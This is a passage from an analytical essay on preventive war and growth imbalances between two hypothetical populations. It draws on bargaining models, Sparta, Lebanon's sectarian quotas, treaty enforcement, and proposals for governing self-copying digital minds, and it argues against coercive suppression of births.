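where c is Slow's war cost plus d times Fast's, both measured in years' worth of the prize. This is Powell's general condition applied to Slow and Fast.

The table applies it to several cases. Slow starts with a 50% chance of winning in all of them.

| Slow's chance next year | Discount rate | War cost c | p − dp′ | (1 − d)(1 + c) | War? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.75% (growth gap of 1%) | 3% | 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.036 | No |
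| 20% (sudden collapse) | 3% | 0.2 | 0.306 | 0.036 | Yes |
| 20% (sudden collapse) | 3% | 10 | 0.306 | 0.33 | No |
| 49.75% (growth gap of 1%) | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.0030 | 0.0012 | Yes |

With a discount rate of 3% and a war with small losses, Fast would have to outgrow Slow by about 9% a year for Slow to attack. Ordinary differences in birth rates are far smaller. A new weapon that only Fast had, or a population of minds that could copy themselves, might be enough.

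A war cost of 0.2 is also optimistic, since it means both sides together lose only about ten weeks' worth of the prize. Powell cites an average length of about 15 months for 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985. Civil wars last much longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. If Slow and Fast shared a state and together lost five years' worth of the prize by fighting, Fast would have to more than double its strength in a single year before war became unavoidable.

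### How a peaceful decline can end in displacement

When the condition is not met, Fast can keep the peace by giving Slow a share of each year's prize. Suppose Fast always offers just enough to stop Slow from attacking, the discount rate is 3%, and each side would lose a tenth of a year's prize in a war. With a growth gap of 1%, Fast has to give Slow about 58% of the prize in the first year. This is more than half because Slow needs compensation for being weaker later. The share falls to 31% after 110 years, 13% after 220 years, and 1% after 460 years.

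Slow never makes a mistake, because each year the payment is worth at least as much to it as a war would be. But it still loses almost everything without a war. Powell describes a similar result of Fearon's, in which one state keeps conceding land that makes its rival stronger. The two never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly.

A concession that changes the odds suddenly is more dangerous. Suppose that Fast has been gaining one valley after another and now wants a mountain pass that protects the rest of Slow's land. If Fast can dictate the terms and both sides are very patient, Powell's calculations imply that even a small jump in Fast's chance of winning can start a war. If Slow can dictate the terms, it keeps more of what is saved by avoiding war and can concede more. In that case, if war would permanently destroy a tenth of the prize, it would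 take a jump of about 11 percentage points to start one. Slow should decide early which places it can't safely give up, because a series of concessions that look harmless may lead up to a demand for one of them.

### Why patience can make war more likely

The table's last row has the same growth gap as the first, but the result is war because both sides care far more about the distant future. With c at 0.2, a 1% gap leads to war whenever the discount rate is below about 0.36% a year. This matters for Slow, which wants its values to last for centuries. Writers on the long-term future often argue that people's welfare should not count for less merely because they live later, and a population that accepted this would discount very little.

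Very patient populations may fight even if a war does lasting damage. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extends the analysis to shifts in power over many periods and finds that a slow but persistent shift can cause a preventive war.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a war would permanently destroy a tenth of the prize and that the discount rate is 0.1%. Slow has an even chance of winning a war now, so fighting is worth 45% of the whole stream to it. If Fast instead handed over the entire prize every year for 150 years, Slow would get only 14% of the stream's value. By then Fast would have an 82% chance of winning a war, and what it could be trusted to leave Slow from that point on would be worth another 23%. The total is 37%, less than the 45% Slow expects from fighting. At a discount rate of 3%, the first 150 years would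 be worth 99% of the stream, so Slow would accept the offer.

Krainin also finds that the war may be delayed. Slow's odds of winning hardly change in a year, so it can accept this year's payment and attack next year with almost the same odds. So decades of peace would not prove that the two populations had solved the problem.

The calculation assumes, however, that everybody knows the growth gap will last and the prize will still matter. A 1% chance each year that some unrelated change would make the prize worthless would have the same effect as adding about one percentage point to the discount rate, and Slow would no longer have a reason to attack. Demographic forecasts have often failed within a few decades, and a population can care about people 150 years from now without knowing what they will be fighting over.

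### Other pressures towards an attack

The side that strikes first may have an advantage. If each population had a 56% chance of winning when it attacked first and a 44% chance when its rival did, and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, each could expect slightly more than half of the original prize by attacking first. No division could give both that much. Powell treats this as another form of the same problem, because a side that keeps talking lets the other take the advantage. Slow's plans could also provoke Fast. Anyone in Fast who follows the argument for suppression can see that Slow has a reason to attack early, so Fast may decide to attack even earlier.

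A strong defensive advantage has the opposite effect. If attackers need three times the defenders' strength, Slow can't conquer an equal rival, but it is safe from Fast for 110 years.

Powell identifies another motive for war, which can exist even when neither side is growing faster. Keeping up an army that can deter a rival forever may cost more than a war that removes the rival. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent deterrence might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government."

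In the earlier example, Slow spent 17% of its income to stay safe from a much richer Fast, and the two together spent about 6% of their joint income on arms. By Powell's reasoning, if both were very patient and a war would permanently destroy less than that share of their joint income, at least one of them would prefer to fight. That side could easily be Fast, since it would be more likely to win. The saving on arms would disappear if the winner then had to pay for an army to control the loser.

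Slow's leaders may prefer war even when a settlement would be better for Slow as a whole. Suppose that Slow has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the prize. Slow as a whole should then accept any settlement that gives it more than 63%, and Fast should be willing to concede up to 73%. But suppose that Slow's ruling party gets 80% of Slow's share when in office and 20% when out of office, and expects a 50% chance of staying in office if Slow settles and a 90% chance if Slow wins a war. Under Powell's model of rival factions, the party would reject any settlement that gave Slow less than 93%, which is more than Fast would concede. Citizens who are told that their way of life depends on a war should therefore ask what the people telling them so would lose if there were peace.

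### Sparta and the helots

The ancient Greek city of Sparta is the best-known example of a small and shrinking population that ruled a larger one by force. Its full citizens, the Spartiates, lived on the produce of land worked by helots, a subject people who could not leave. Herodotus put the number of adult male Spartiates at about 8,000 in 480 BC. The next year, he says, 5,000 of them went to fight the Persians at Plataea and took seven helots each. The total number of helots is unknown, but modern estimates range from under 100,000 to around 200,000.

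Sparta controlled the helots by terror, with occasional rewards. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, says that Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not be a religious offence. Selected young Spartans hid in the countryside by day and killed helots at night. According to Thucydides, the Spartans once invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward and claim their freedom. They chose about 2,000 and then secretly killed them, because they thought the men with the most spirit were most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt this story. Sparta did free other helots in return for military service, and came to depend on them as its own numbers fell.

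Maintaining this system restricted the citizens' own freedom. Boys left home at about seven for years of harsh public training, and men ate in military messes and could not take up a trade. Even so, a great earthquake in about 464 BC set off a helot revolt that took years to put down. Around 399 BC a man named Cinadon plotted to overthrow the Spartiates. Xenophon reports that Cinadon asked a possible recruit to count the Spartiates in the marketplace, and that there were about 40 among more than 4,000 other people.

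In 371 BC Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra. About 700 Spartiates fought and 400 of them died. Sparta probably had no more than about 1,500 by then, so their number had fallen by at least 1.5% a year since 480. The Thebans then invaded Spartan territory and freed Messenia, where many of the helots lived. Sparta had held much of the region for roughly three centuries, and it never recovered its former power.

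Ancient and modern writers disagree about why the citizen body shrank. Aristotle thought it shrank because gifts, inheritance and dowries had put the land in a few hands. A Spartiate who could no longer contribute his share to the common meals lost his full citizenship, so the number of citizens could fall even if the number of their descendants did not. Other writers emphasise deaths in the earthquake and in war, or rich families that had few children to keep their estates together. Sparta tried to raise the birth rate by excusing fathers of three sons from military service and fathers of four from all public burdens. Aristotle thought this made matters worse, because larger families divided their land among more heirs, some of whom became poor.

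If loss of status was the main cause, Sparta could have saved itself by admitting more citizens, but it kept its membership rules and lost its power. Admitting more citizens would have meant sharing land and privileges with people it had treated as inferiors, some of them former helots.

Sparta is an imperfect model for Slow. The Spartiates needed the helots' labour, whereas Slow can feed itself, and they declined more because their own numbers fell than because of any growth among the helots. Still, their history shows that a minority can suppress a larger population for many generations. It also suggests that a serious military defeat can end such a system. Any outside enemy could offer the helots freedom, so the Spartiates were safe only as long as they never lost badly.

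### Whether self-preservation justifies it

Slow's members can make a serious case for using force. People may fight to save their community from destruction, and few would say that they must wait until resistance is hopeless. If all four premises hold, Slow will be weaker each year, so if it must wait until Fast does something wrong, it may have to wait until force can no longer succeed. Slow's future children also have interests, and they can't defend themselves now.

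The usual standard for striking first is far stricter than this. In a dispute with Britain over the burning of the American ship *Caroline* in 1837, the US secretary of state Daniel Webster argued that the need for self-defence must be immediate and overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate. Slow has plenty of time to deliberate, because the growth gap takes 220 years to reduce it to a tenth of the combined population.

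Fast's members also have not attacked anyone. A couple who have a third child do no harm to Slow, and neither does the child. Any harm would come from what a later majority chose to do, such as seizing land or rewriting property laws. Suppression would punish today's families for decisions that people not yet born might never make. It would fall equally on couples who would have had two children anyway and couples whose children would have joined Slow.

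The methods are as hard to defend as the motive. To limit births in a hostile population, Slow would have to monitor pregnancies, impose heavy penalties and probably force those who resisted to undergo sterilisation or abortion. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, imposing measures intended to prevent births within a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide if done with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Slow's policy might fall outside that definition if it wanted only to keep Fast at its present size, but the policy would still be wrong.

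Governments have used coercion of this kind on their own citizens. India sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure, and voters removed the government in 1977. Fast's members could not vote out Slow's government unless Slow gave them the vote. With 10 million people in each population, they would then make up half the electorate and could block the policy, so Slow would have to deny them political rights for as long as the policy lasted.

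If groups were generally permitted to attack before their position worsened, anyone who wanted a neighbour's land could use that permission too. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45, and that he was determined to take more "living space" before then. He too argued that his people's future was at stake and that the chance to act would pass.

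How much force Slow may use should depend on what it stands to lose. If it faces only relative displacement, Fast has taken nothing from it, and no one has a right to remain half of the world's population. Absolute displacement would be a grave wrong, but it would normally involve acts that Slow could see and resist, such as an invasion or a law confiscating its property. If Slow waits for those acts, it will have to resist them from a weaker position. This is the strongest reason to build defences early, but it doesn't justify controlling millions of families who may never threaten anyone.

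### Too much control and too little

Carlsmith argues that people should openly face the trade-off between two dangers, both of which he finds frightening. He warns that with too little control, competition may reward whoever gives up most of what makes life good, but that too much control lets whoever holds power impose one vision on everybody else.

He also doubts that anyone could stop unwanted competition completely. The controllers would need to foresee new threats, settle conflicts among themselves and keep their own values from drifting, while leaving their society able to learn. Selection also happens among ideas and firms as well as among families, and it isn't clear which of these kinds of selection a government would have to stop. Slow would face the same problem at home once it had stopped Fast's growth. Some of its own families would still be larger than others, and if growth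 alone justified force, it would justify force against those families too.

Using force might also lead to a different result from the one intended. Carlsmith observes that supporters of strong control tend to compare unrestrained competition with the best version of control, when they may get a totalitarian or incompetent version instead. He mentions stagnation and the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep out newcomers who would do better. Assadi has a similar worry about attempts to prevent what he calls value erosion, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competition. He thinks value erosion may be a danger on the scale of extinction, but that these attempts may fail or create serious risks of their own.

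How much control is worth having depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might have some value. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and consciousness may come with such intelligence. Their world might be like nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. But he thinks it is likely enough to be terrible that nobody should simply let it happen. In the discussion after his talk, he regretted the word "locusts" because it makes the rivals sound like pests.

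Carlsmith's regret is even more appropriate when the rivals are human. Fast's members love their children and can keep agreements, so too little control is much less dangerous than in the cases that worry him most, while too much control is just as dangerous. His argument for constraining competition supports a ban on creating agents that nobody could live with, but it gives very little support to limiting a neighbour's births by force.

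### What suppression would do to Slow

Slow could probably supply the guards. Military planners have often used a rough figure of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants to control a hostile population. At that ratio, controlling Fast's 10 million members would take 200,000 guards, or one in 50 of Slow's members.

The effect on Slow's character would be harder to contain. A population that limited the size of its families partly for its children's sake would need soldiers willing to take away other people's children or prevent their birth, and schools that taught the next generation why this was right. Officials whose careers depended on the threat from Fast would have little reason to report that it had passed. In Schmookler's parable, peaceful tribes come to resemble an aggressor in order to survive, whereas Slow would become an aggressor before anyone had attacked it.

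Whether Slow had then lost its values depends on what they were. If it cared only about its own members' comfort and numbers, it could suppress Fast and remain much as it was, as the Spartiates kept their customs while they terrorised the helots. If it also valued freedom in family life, or the welfare of people outside the group, it would have given those values up as soon as the policy began. Even if Slow meant the controls to be temporary, each generation of its leaders would find it more dangerous to lift them than to keep them, because Fast's people would still want large families and would now also have a reason for revenge.

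## Negotiating and enforcing limits on growth

Fast might agree to limit its growth if Slow offered something in return, such as money, territory or a promise not to attack. If Fast's voters hated the limits, they could then remove the government responsible, which they could not do under an occupying army. Slow has the most to offer early on, while it might still win a war. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* works out one bargain for two groups with equal power and another for an 80–20 split. If Fast's annual growth rate were one percentage point higher than Slow's, they would go from equal power to an 80–20 split in about 140 years.

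Fast's promises are also hardest to trust when its power is growing, and this problem can lead a declining state to preventive war. A treaty therefore has to give Fast reasons to comply that will still hold once Fast is stronger.

### Four possible terms

The two populations could cap their numbers or tax growth. They could also divide the land permanently and let each side have as many children as it likes, or share political power in a fixed ratio regardless of their numbers.

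| Term | What inspectors must check | Who gains by cheating | What happens as Fast grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on numbers | Births, deaths and migration | Parents who want more children; Fast's government, about 20 years later | Fast gains no strength from numbers once it reaches the cap |
| Fixed division of land | Borders and ownership | Fast, once its own land is crowded | Fast has more reason to break the treaty and more power to do it |
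| Tax on extra members | Births and payments | Fast, from the first unpaid bill | Fast pays more every year to a weaker neighbour |
| Fixed political weight | Seats, offices and who belongs to which group | Fast's politicians, and anyone who can change the membership rules | Each of Fast's voters counts for less |

A cap is the only one of the four options that stops the balance of power from shifting. It is also fairly easy to verify. If Fast secretly kept growing at 1% a year and inspectors could count its people to within 3%, they would notice after about three years, when Slow would still have more than 49% of the combined population. But Fast's government would have to restrict births among its own people, using many of the methods that make suppression so hard to defend.

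With the three-to-one defensive advantage from the earlier example, a looser cap of 25 million would protect Slow and still let Fast grow without restriction for about 90 years. In that time, Fast's people might come to want smaller families anyway.

Dividing the land between Fast and Slow doesn't require limits on family size, and satellites can monitor the border. Fast's growth then crowds its own people rather than Slow's. Suppose landowners receive 30% of income, technology doesn't change, and Fast grows to 100 million people on its original half. Its average income would fall by half, and an extra field would be worth five times as much to Fast as to Slow. Slow could profit by leasing some fields to Fast. If it refused, Fast would have a strong motive to take them.

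A tax on growth lets Fast's people decide how much an extra child is worth to them. Suppose Fast pays Slow 5% of an average income each year for each of its members above 10 million, and the two have the same average income. When Fast has 20 million members, it pays 2.5% of its income. At 100 million it pays 4.5%, which raises the income of Slow's 10 million people by 45%. By then Slow relies heavily on payments from a neighbour ten times its size that could stop paying at any time.

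Fixed political weights apply only where the two groups share a state or another institution. There is little need for inspectors to count people, because the ratio of seats is public. But the two sides must agree on who belongs to each group, and Fast's voters must accept that when they outnumber Slow's ten to one, each has a tenth of a Slow voter's influence.

### Fixed shares of power in Lebanon

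Lebanon has used fixed weights for more than 80 years. A 1932 census, taken under French rule, found that Christians were just over half of residents. When Lebanon became independent in 1943, Christian and Muslim leaders agreed to the unwritten National Pact. The president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and by convention the speaker of parliament came to be a Shia Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims and Druze, which gave Christians 54 of the 99 seats from 1960.

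Muslims had larger families, and more Christians emigrated. By the 1970s Muslims were probably the majority, but nobody could prove it because the government never held another census. Muslim leaders demanded a larger share of power, and many Christian leaders feared that any concession would lead to more. Civil war broke out in 1975 and lasted 15 years, killing more than 100,000 people.

In 1989 surviving members of Lebanon's parliament met at Taif in Saudi Arabia and agreed to divide its seats equally between Christians and Muslims. They also moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. The agreement called for an eventual end to sectarian quotas in politics, but they are still in place.

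The dispute over fixed shares of power was only one cause of Lebanon's civil war. Palestinian armed groups had moved their main base there after Jordan expelled them in 1970–71, and Syria and Israel both intervened. Some of the fiercest fighting in the later years was between rival Christian forces or rival Shia ones. So the war doesn't prove that fixed shares must lead to violence, though they left Muslims with a grievance that no ordinary election could settle.

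Lebanon also shows that fixed weights can protect a group for a long time while its share of the population shrinks. Christians are now perhaps a third of Lebanon's citizens, which implies that the rest of the population has outgrown them by about 0.8% a year since 1932, close to the growth gap between Slow and Fast. Even after losing their majority and fighting a long war, Christians still have half of the seats in parliament.

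But seats matter less when a group can hold power without them. Hezbollah, a Shia movement that emerged during the war, kept its weapons when the other militias disbanded, and for years it could resist the government by force. The quotas have also made citizenship contentious, because new citizens can change the relative sizes of the sects. Lebanese women generally can't pass their nationality to children they have with foreign husbands, and defenders of this rule often argue that changing it would upset the sectarian balance. Slow and Fast would face similar disputes over converts and the children of mixed marriages.

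### Enforcing promises without a government

If no higher authority can punish cheating, the two populations must deter it in some other way. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining a climate treaty first deposit large sums with a third party, which would keep the money of any country that broke the rules. He suggests that the same method could enforce a peace treaty.

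The deposit has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. In the tax example, Fast could eventually save 4.5% of its income every year by refusing to pay. At a discount rate of 3%, that saving is worth a year and a half of Fast's income, and more if Fast continues to grow. A deposit could grow to that size through interest, but it would deter cheating only if its holder could refuse to return it to the most powerful country in the region.

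The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who limited their own fishing in the 1970s. They restricted the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. Each licensed fisher drew a place by lot and moved along by one every day, so everybody had a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored and enforced these rules themselves. Assadi uses the case to answer Hardin, who thought only a state could prevent people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing private property.

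The rotation treated everyone equally, so no fisher had reason to think that others were getting a better deal. Slow and Fast could use a similar rotation in a shared fishery, but no fisher in Alanya was gradually becoming ten times as strong as the others. Slow would need allies who could punish Fast together, as the other fishers could act together against one cheat.

Machines might do some of the enforcing. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", Bostrom and Shulman's idea for robots that former rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design, and a 2015 programming competition showed how difficult that could be. Contestants had to write a nuclear inspection program that looked honest to experts but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data it analysed,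 so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead and a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. A program for counting births could contain a similar trick.

### Agreements about minds that can copy themselves

Inspections every few years would be too slow if Fast consisted of copied minds. A political party that started with one supporter and doubled every ten days could have 10 million voters in less than eight months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds.

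Shulman and Bostrom make a similar argument about welfare. A basic income for every citizen can coexist with unrestricted human reproduction for a long time, but with digital minds it would require limits on copying almost immediately. If supporting the first minds took 1% of a country's income and their number doubled every ten days, supporting them all would take the country's entire income after about 66 days. They describe the demand for support from such a population as effectively insatiable.

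One of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions resembles a fixed political weight. If someone illegally made many copies, the law might give those copies less political power than similar minds that came into existence legally. This would remove much of the reason for making them. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the copies could have the same moral status as other minds, but think practical reasons might still justify treating them differently. The rule is troubling because the copies didn't choose how they came to exist.

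A fixed division of computer hardware would remove the need to count votes or minds. Fast could run as many copies as it liked on its own machines, and any crowding would affect only Fast. But Bostrom and Shulman want regulators to prevent anyone from creating minds whose lives would not be good enough, and a company or state that made minds for profit might not care about them as parents care about their children. A treaty that protected Slow's hardware but set no rules for how Fast treated the minds on its own could leave billions of them suffering.

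Enforcing such rules would mean inspecting private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to a machine, report whether it found a crime, and discard its memory of everything else. Both sides could check the inspector's source code. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that cryptography might make some activities easier to hide.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds some of the propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though their writers were adapting a declaration of human rights to beings that might not fit the concept. If minds can merge, share parts or run for only a minute, it isn't obvious what voting rules should count as one voter, or what a treaty should count as one member of Fast.

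Digital minds might also find it easier to keep promises. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance if others could scan them and confirm their motives. Fast's leaders could then make a promise in the first year that they could not break in year 200. Assadi is more doubtful, since an AI system resembling today's machine learning models might understand its own code no better than people understand their brains. He also points out that new technology could help deception as much as honesty.

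### What Slow and Fast could trade

Both sides can gain from an agreement if they want different things. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether groups with different values could reach a much better outcome by trading. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. Each group could get nearly everything it wanted if the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach.

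Slow and Fast could make a smaller version of this bargain. Suppose they are dividing ten equal provinces, one of which is Slow's homeland. Slow values its homeland at 82 points out of 100 and each of the other provinces at 2. Fast wants room for its children, so it values every province at 10. If they split each province in half, both get 50 points. If Slow keeps its homeland and Fast takes the other nine provinces, Slow gets 82 points and Fast gets 90.

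This agreement might enforce itself. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of everything. Even if Fast were certain to win, it would end up with 90 points, which is what it already has, so its threats to attack would not be credible, however large it became. More generally, Slow is safe if what it keeps is worth no more to Fast than what Fast would lose in a war. A population that wants only to go on living as it does in one place can ask for little enough to meet this condition. But if a new weapon let Fast take the homeland with almost no damage, the agreement would lose this protection.

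Slow could not make this trade if it valued all ten provinces equally, because Fast would lose exactly as much as Slow gained from each province. Forethought expects little gain from trade when both sides' values are linear in resources, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last, unless one use of the resources satisfies both sides. For example, a group that cares about happiness and a group that cares about wisdom might build a society whose members are both happy and wise.

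Similar groups can find it harder to compromise than very different ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but want to worship different gods. Two populations that each wanted the most descendants would have the same problem. If Slow decided to race Fast for territory, Fast would find it harder to offer a deal that satisfied Slow.

A locust, which wants only growth, has very little to trade. Fast's members also care about safety, comfort and good schools, so they may accept slower growth in return for more of these. A locust would give up some growth only in exchange for resources that let it grow at least as much somewhere else, so whatever it received would strengthen it. It also has no reason to share a valley, because it would use up everything there. Deterrence might still keep it from attacking a well-defended homeland if the attack would use up more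 resources than it gained.

Trade can also go wrong between groups that could benefit from it. Forethought warns that one side might threaten to do something the other finds terrible unless the other hands over resources. If Slow loved forests, Fast could threaten to burn the ones on its own side of the border. A group too scrupulous to make such threats could lose most of its resources to groups that made them. A majority with no interest in Slow's way of life might also vote to ban it.

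Despite this, Forethought recommends giving some resources to groups whose wants are easy to satisfy, because a very small share could give them nearly everything they care about. Slow is such a group if it mainly wants to keep its homeland, but not if it wants its values to guide most of the future.

### Why Bostrom wants a single authority

A treaty between two populations doesn't bind a third. Suppose Slow and Fast each keep to 10 million members, while a neighbour that also has 10 million refuses to sign and grows by 1% a year. The neighbour outgrows them both, as Fast outgrew Slow before the treaty, and after about 290 years Slow and Fast together make up only a tenth of the total.

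Bostrom argues that a local power trying to control evolution within its borders will be outgrown by rivals that care only about output, unless its policies happen to maximise output too. It can tax the types it fears and protect the ones it values, but selection then acts among countries instead of among the people inside them. If protecting its way of life lowers a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, its economy will be 39% smaller than an otherwise identical rival's after a century. Eventually the country becomes marginal, disappears or gives up the policy.

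A singleton, or single world authority, has no rivals to fall behind, so it can tax some types of mind and subsidise others even when this reduces output. Bostrom would ban only the most dangerous types, because others that threaten valued ways of life may be very productive. A singleton could tax large families just enough to pay for protecting Slow's territory, and otherwise let Fast grow.

Bostrom says the singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful and benevolent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people everywhere enforce. It could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, as long as it could step in when one threatened its constitution. He suggests that if it settled space, it could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws, and delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

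He sees a long historical trend towards larger political units and thinks better surveillance, lie detection or a series of disasters could bring a singleton closer. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government which lasted a million years and then broke up would still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. One country might also conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% today to 95%.

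Bostrom's argument is strongest where the faster-growing power can take what the slower one has. If defence takes few enough resources, or if Slow claims so little that attacking it isn't worthwhile, Slow can become a tiny part of the world economy and still keep its policies. Slow needs a singleton mainly if it wants a large share of the future or can't defend even a small share.

A world government might also fail to protect Slow. If everyone had one vote, Fast would control the government as soon as it had most of the voters. Slow would need a constitution that guaranteed its land or its share of power, and Fast's majority would have the same complaints about this that Lebanese Muslims had about the 6:5 ratio. No neighbouring armies would exist to overturn a worldwide constitution, but Slow would have nowhere to go if the majority abolished it.

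Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a regime might last because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and its leaders could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. If a world government had a 1% chance each century of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would probably become one within 7,000 years. Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation among many powers may be a safer aim. Bostrom doesn't claim that people should start building a singleton now, and he isn't sure that evolution is heading for disaster without one.

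### Assadi's minimum probability

Assadi calls a future that competition has decided an evolutionary future. He combines his three conditions for preventing it into a formula for its minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each of the three failures has a 50% chance, the probability is at least 12.5%. Assadi gives no estimates. He wants to show that to dismiss the danger, someone has to be very confident about at least one of the conditions. The later chances also depend on the earlier failures. In a world that couldn't form a government, powerful countries may distrust each other, which would probably make coordination harder too. If this raised the second and third chances to 80%, the minimum would be 32%.

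These figures apply only if humanity survives and keeps control of AI long enough for competition to decide the outcome. Assadi therefore multiplies them by the probability that this happens. If that probability is 80%, the minimum falls from 12.5% to 10%.

The formula assumes that competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. If it would win in only 60% of those cases, the 12.5% falls to 7.5%, which is no longer a minimum for people who think competition might win even less often. But a world government might exist and still govern badly. If an evolutionary future had a 10% chance even when at least one condition was present, that would add almost nine percentage points, for a total of about 16%.

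Even an evolutionary future would not necessarily displace Slow, because the competing powers might have no use for the land it lived on.
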